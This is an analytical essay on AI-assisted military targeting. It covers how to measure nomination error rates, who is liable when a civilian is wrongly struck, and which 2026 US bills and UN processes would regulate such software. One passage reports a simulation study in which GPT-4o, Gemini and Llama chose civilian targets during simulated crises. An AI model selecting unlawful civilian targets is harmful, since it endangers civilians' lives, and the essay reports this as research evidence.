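Software can plausibly make targeting more accurate. It can watch video without tiring, and it can compare every building on a list with last week's satellite pictures when analysts have time for only a few. Bringing records together can also expose human mistakes. Kraus recounts that in Afghanistan, Palantir's earlier software revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Humans working without Maven have also made terrible errors. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

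One member of the Maven team claimed those ten people would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone feeds sooner. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who promise to save lives never specify how. Kraus thinks she was too sceptical, because software can spot civilians whom soldiers miss, but he finds the overall effect on civilian deaths unclear.

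Whether the claim about the 2021 strike holds depends on what kind of mistake it was. If the crew had failed to see people near the target, computer vision might well have helped. But Crootof describes the victims as misidentified, and detecting a person in a video doesn't establish who he is. The general claim that a machine can't be worse than a human is false, given Maven's early results.

Showing that software reduces targeting errors would require a test in which software and analysts judge the same cases and someone else establishes the right answers. The test should include analysts alone, the software alone, and analysts using the software, since armies use the third arrangement and it isn't necessarily the best. If analysts alone get 10 per cent of nominations wrong and analysts using the software get 5 per cent wrong, auditors would need to check about 430 names from each group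 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the error rates were 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, they would need about 4,700 from each.

Tests could most easily start with buildings. Recent pictures, directories or a phone call can usually establish whether a site is now a school, whereas members of an armed group try to keep their membership secret. The Pentagon could take a random sample of old entries from its target database, have software and analysts look separately for changes of use, and compare both sets of findings with a careful investigation of each site. It could publish the error rates without revealing any targets.

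Simulations can reveal some problems before an army buys a system. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the choice of model can change the number of unlawful targets almost fourfold. The models are now old and had no special preparation for military use. Drinkall also didn't test officers on the same crises, so the results can't show whether software is better or worse than people.

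Even if software does lower the error rate, it might not protect civilians, because the number of strikes can rise. Suppose a force strikes 2,000 targets in a month that analysts prepared by hand, and 3 per cent are wrong, which makes 60 mistakes. With software it strikes 13,000, and only 1 per cent are wrong, which makes 130. The force could truthfully report that it had cut its error rate by two-thirds, although it had attacked more than twice as many wrong targets. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what the additional 11,000 strikes achieved, which an audit of the target list cannot measure.

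## Who answers for a wrong nomination, and what rules are proposed?

Suppose a scoring system wrongly classifies a teacher as a fighter, and a state kills him in a strike. His family may want compensation from the state and a prison sentence for somebody responsible. Different rules govern the two claims, and the family can win compensation even if a prosecution fails.

### The state and the soldier

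A state owes reparation when an act legally attributable to it breaks an international obligation. *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) describes this as the civil side of the law. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a war that violates the protocol's rules must also pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming a junior officer or a program. The UN's International Law Commission considered recognizing state crimes as well but dropped the idea, so only individuals can be guilty of war crimes.

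In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft bombed the Ethiopian town of Mekele and hit a school. The commission that settled claims from the war didn't find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but in 2004 it held Eritrea liable for a "lack of essential care", as Lubin recounts. It found that the crews were "utterly inexperienced" and badly prepared, and that Eritrea had done too little afterwards to prevent a repetition.

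The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 led to a similar split. The US military's own investigation concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and made condolence payments, but nobody stood trial.

The Mekele award shows that a state can be held liable for unintended civilian harm, so Lubin goes too far when he writes that no existing framework provides for this. But he is right that if an attack broke no rule, the government owes a victim's family nothing, and any payment is a matter of policy.

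### When is a mistake a defence?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally attack civilians. Under Article 30, the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", a phrase the court's appeal judges have read as virtual certainty.

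Under Article 32, a mistake of fact clears the accused if it means he lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires, even if the mistake was unreasonable. An officer who sincerely believes a teacher is a fighter has not intended to attack a civilian, however foolish the belief. But judges may treat the implausibility of the belief as evidence that he didn't really hold it.

A separate rule makes commanders guilty if they should have known that their troops were committing crimes and failed to act. But it needs a crime by the troops to begin with, and an honest mistake isn't one. (The United States and Israel haven't joined the statute. The ICC claims jurisdiction over their nationals for crimes on a member's territory, which both governments dispute.)

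The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a lower threshold, holding in *Galić* that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but not merely negligently. ICC judges read Article 30 as excluding recklessness in a 2009 decision in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. A reckless attack on civilians could therefore be a crime under the tribunal's law but not under the ICC's.

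Lawyers disagree about whether an honest but unreasonable mistake violates the law of war, apart from whether it is a crime. The basic rule prohibits making civilians "the object of attack". On one reading, an officer who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter hasn't made a civilian the object of attack, though he may have violated the duty to verify. The American manual's emphasis on good faith and an "honest and genuine belief" is closer to this reading. On the other reading, which Haque holds and the *Galić* judges' test supports, the belief must also be reasonable.

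If an officer skipped a feasible check, he broke the duty to verify on either reading, so the dispute matters less than it seems. It matters when he did all the checks but drew an absurd conclusion from the results, because he is then clearly at fault only on the second reading. That reading also seems better, since otherwise the least sceptical officer in a headquarters would have the most legal freedom to attack.

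### Approving a name when one in ten is wrong

A commander has read an audit that found one nomination in ten to be wrong, which is close to the error rate reported for Lavender. He approves the next name without asking for anything more, and the man turns out to be the teacher.

The commander's lawyer would call it an accident, since the commander would have spared the teacher had he known. The lawyer would also argue that the law allows attacks despite some doubt, and that 90 per cent is more certainty than many soldiers have when they fire. The lawyer could add that other commanders run equally large risks without measuring them, and that punishing the one who commissioned an audit would be perverse because it would soon teach forces not to test anything.

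A prosecutor would call this recklessness and would consider the strikes together rather than one at a time. If the mistakes are independent, a commander who approves 44 such names can be 99 per cent sure that at least one is a civilian. After several hundred, the commander can confidently predict that civilians will be killed by mistake. Those deaths begin to look like a consequence in the ordinary course of events, which might meet even the ICC's standard.

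The defence can reasonably reply that any commander in a long campaign knows some civilians will die, and that this knowledge alone isn't a crime. The prosecutor can answer that those civilians are bystanders, whereas the force aims at the people wrongly nominated. But the crime is usually charged attack by attack, and the commander still doesn't know that any particular target is a civilian. The strongest point against him is that he could have found out more. If half an hour with the file would have revealed a teacher's salary and timetable, he took an unnecessary risk, which is close to the ordinary meaning of recklessness.

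The third description is that the method itself was indiscriminate. The Protocol bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and methods that can't be directed at one. On this argument, a commander who treats mistakes as a percentage attacks the people on a list as a group, without ever deciding about the teacher individually, much as an artillery officer might shell a village because nine in ten of the people in it are fighters.

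The comparison with the village is only partly fair. A shell can hit anyone near where it lands, whereas each strike from a list is aimed at one man whom the system has picked out, usually correctly. A method that finds a real target nine times in ten can evidently be directed at one. The charge would be much stronger against a force that attacked from a list like SKYNET's, where perhaps 99 names in 100 were wrong, and Wolf makes it only in cases of that kind.

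So the likely legal result depends on what else the commander could have done. If he had no feasible way to learn more and good reason to strike now, the teacher's death would be a tragic mistake under most readings of the law, though not under the Dutch reading of the doubt rule. If he had time to open a file and didn't, the state has probably broken its duty to verify. A court applying the Yugoslavia tribunal's law might also convict him, but at the ICC he would probably go free.

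Because criminal guilt depends on what the commander knew, commanders are legally safer if they never order an audit, which gives them an incentive not to order one.

### A duty of care for intelligence agencies

Lubin would remove that advantage by asking what a competent agency should have known. He opens his article with an Israeli strike on Deir al-Balah, in Gaza, that killed a family of eight in November 2019. The army had listed the site as a target belonging to Islamic Jihad. Nobody checked whether the group still used it or whether civilians were there, although herders had been living in its shacks for some time. A military spokesperson then said the strike had targeted a rocket commander, who turned out to be unknown to Israeli intelligence. Israeli officials called the strike "an innocent mistake".

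Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. An analyst at a civilian agency who labelled the site months earlier may have done neither. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it declared that the article bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above. The law regulates how states collect intelligence in war, for instance by forbidding the torture of prisoners to obtain it, but has very few rules on how they must analyse it. Courts judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done, which includes relying on analysts.

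Under Lubin's "reasonable intelligence agency" test, a state would have to compensate victims when its intelligence work fell below a professional standard of care. The test doesn't address whether a commander or an analyst should be punished. A court would examine how well the agency verified, debated and documented its conclusions. Lubin excludes failures caused by limited money, staff or sources. He concentrates on air strikes because forces usually plan them in advance and so have time to take care.

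The professional standard can come from military practice as well as from lawyers. Lubin quotes an Israeli air force officer who said in an interview that target files need checking every few months, because someone could empty a weapons store and "build a kindergarten". The school in Minab is an example. An analyst recorded its change of use, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Each person in the chain might truthfully say they didn't know. Under a duty of care, that wouldn't excuse the state, because a reasonable agency would have connected the two systems or checked again.

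The gap may be narrower than Lubin thinks, because the ICRC already applies the duty of constant care to the development of decision-support software. The exemption for limited resources could also leave much of the rule without effect. An agency with three analysts for 5,000 names a day can say that it lacks staff, even though it chose both numbers. The exemption is easier to defend if it covers only shortages that the agency didn't create.

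### What investigators can't see

Each of these tests depends on facts that only the attacker has. Suppose investigators have the teacher's body and his family's account of his life. This evidence doesn't show why he was targeted. If the software gave him a high score because of a false record, the fault probably lies with the agency. If an officer lowered the cut-off that morning or ignored a warning on the screen, it probably lies with the officer. If the software scored another man correctly and the teacher was carrying that man's phone, it probably lies with whoever had to confirm the target's identity before the strike.

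To tell them apart, investigators need the score, the cut-off and the version of the software in use that day, the records behind the score, and a log of what the reviewer opened and for how long. Human Rights Watch lists several reasons they may never get these. The model may produce no readable account of its reasoning, the government may classify the data, the supplier may treat the program as a trade secret, and often nobody wrote anything down. It adds that unreliable inferences may not be visible on the operator's screen or in reports made after a strike. The US military has said that it can't tell which of its strikes used AI.

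Poor record-keeping protects individuals more than it protects governments. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a state without access to the evidence a "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". A court could therefore draw inferences against a government from a missing log, but it couldn't convict an officer on that basis, because prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the officer knew.

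### American rules in force

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 binds the department's own personnel, and the department can rewrite it. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no error rate or review time. The directive covers weapons, and it is doubtful that it applies to a program that only proposes names.

The Pentagon's broader civilian-harm policy covers identifying risks to civilians before a strike and assessing and responding to harm afterwards, but it sets no limit on wrong nominations. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the policy remains intact on paper, but the resources behind it have shrunk drastically since early 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the administration also sought to close one part of it, the Civilian Protection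 Center of Excellence, but can't do so unless Congress changes the law.

### Bills before Congress

Only one of the 2026 bills contains a measurable limit on error. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the ban for a year only by certifying that the system goes against the commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do "under equivalent conditions". Tests would also have to show that the system misidentifies targets no more often than those operators do.

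That is a real standard, but it has two weaknesses. It is relative, so a system could meet it while being wrong as often as people are, and the Pentagon would need a documented human error rate to apply it. It also applies only to waivers for autonomous weapons, so it would not cover a list that an officer approves name by name.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would do more to help investigators. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. The military would have to keep records of target data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for a later review. The system would also have to show operators the quality of its data in near-real time. These duties would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that recommend targets, among other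 things. A stand-alone program that produces a list of targets might not be covered, because it isn't obviously a weapon system.

Schiff's bill has another gap. It defines an "unintended engagement" mainly as harm to people whom the operators did not intend to target. The operators intended to target the teacher but were wrong about who he was, so the strike on him arguably falls outside that definition.

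Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* applies more directly to lists of nominated people. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that the bill counts "lethal targeting support" as a high-consequence decision. The bill would require audit records for such uses and additional human review of uncertain outputs. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, but its requirements for human judgment concern autonomous weapons.

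Parts of these bills are more likely to become law through the annual defence bill. The Senate committee's version covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes being able to supervise, understand and stop the system. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, test them in realistic conditions, train staff to override them and record failures. The bill's phrase about appropriate human judgment is already in the directive, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting it in a statute would at least stop the Pentagon from removing it without Congress.

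The committee also adopted Slotkin's prohibitions without the waiver, as Just Security notes. That makes the ban on autonomous weapons stricter. But the comparison with human error was a condition of the waiver, so the committee seems to have dropped that comparison too.

The House version would instead order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to systems used for target development and add requirements for testing, auditing and traceability. The Pentagon would write the details. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill and a Senate committee had approved that chamber's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers normally agree on a common text in December or January.

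According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs, or addresses the pace of AI-assisted campaigns. A force could comply with all of them while giving its officers 20 seconds to review each name, as long as it recorded the review time.

Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September 2026 also told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hosted the hearing, and its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, an expert on technology governance and an ethicist. The commission can draw attention to a problem, but it can't amend the defence bill, and the hearing created no obligations.

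### The United Nations and state declarations

In June 2026 states met in Geneva for informal, non-binding exchanges on military AI under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules on issues including data, explainability and human control. Compliance with a moratorium would be easy to measure in principle, though governments could argue about when an AI-generated list is the "basis" for a decision rather than only one input.

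Treaty talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, urged states to use the convention's 2026 Review Conference to start negotiating. It also wants them to pay specific attention to AI-led targeting, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out.

States have also signed non-binding political declarations, including an American-led one on responsible military use of AI, a Paris declaration on human control, and the outcome documents of several international summits. Human Rights Watch thinks the declarations' abstract language of "responsibility" could obscure duties that states already have.

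| Text | Binding? | Does it cover software that only proposes targets? | Measurable limit on error or review time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Doubtful | No |
| Civilian-harm policy | Yes, within the Pentagon | Yes, as part of operations generally | No |
| Slotkin's bill | No, introduced only | No | Yes, the human error rate, for waivers |
| Schiff's bill | No, introduced only | Perhaps, if part of a weapon system | No, but detailed records |
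| Gillibrand's bill | No, introduced only | Yes | No, but audit records |
| Senate defence bill | Not yet | Yes, if used in targeting | No, but two risk tiers |
| House defence bill | Not yet | Yes, through a revised directive | No |
| UN exchanges | No | Yes | No |
| State declarations | No | In general terms | No |

### A rule for stopping

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", which all of these texts lack. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, let independent reviewers examine the data and the approvals, and explain publicly what part the software played. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where some companies set an "error budget" and stop releasing new versions once a service has failed too often. The ICRC has likewise recommended that forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts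 arise about their reliability.

Commanders would object that an enemy could exploit such a rule to switch off a system mid-campaign, by faking evidence of a massacre or putting civilians in harm's way. Requiring credible evidence and limiting the suspension to similar missions reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. The suspension also might not be triggered by 50 strikes that each killed one wrongly nominated man at night, because no single strike would look grave enough, as a strike on a school full of children would. An error budget, as engineers use the term, would catch those errors if the force audited its lists and had to stop when the share of wrong names passed a limit set in writing beforehand.
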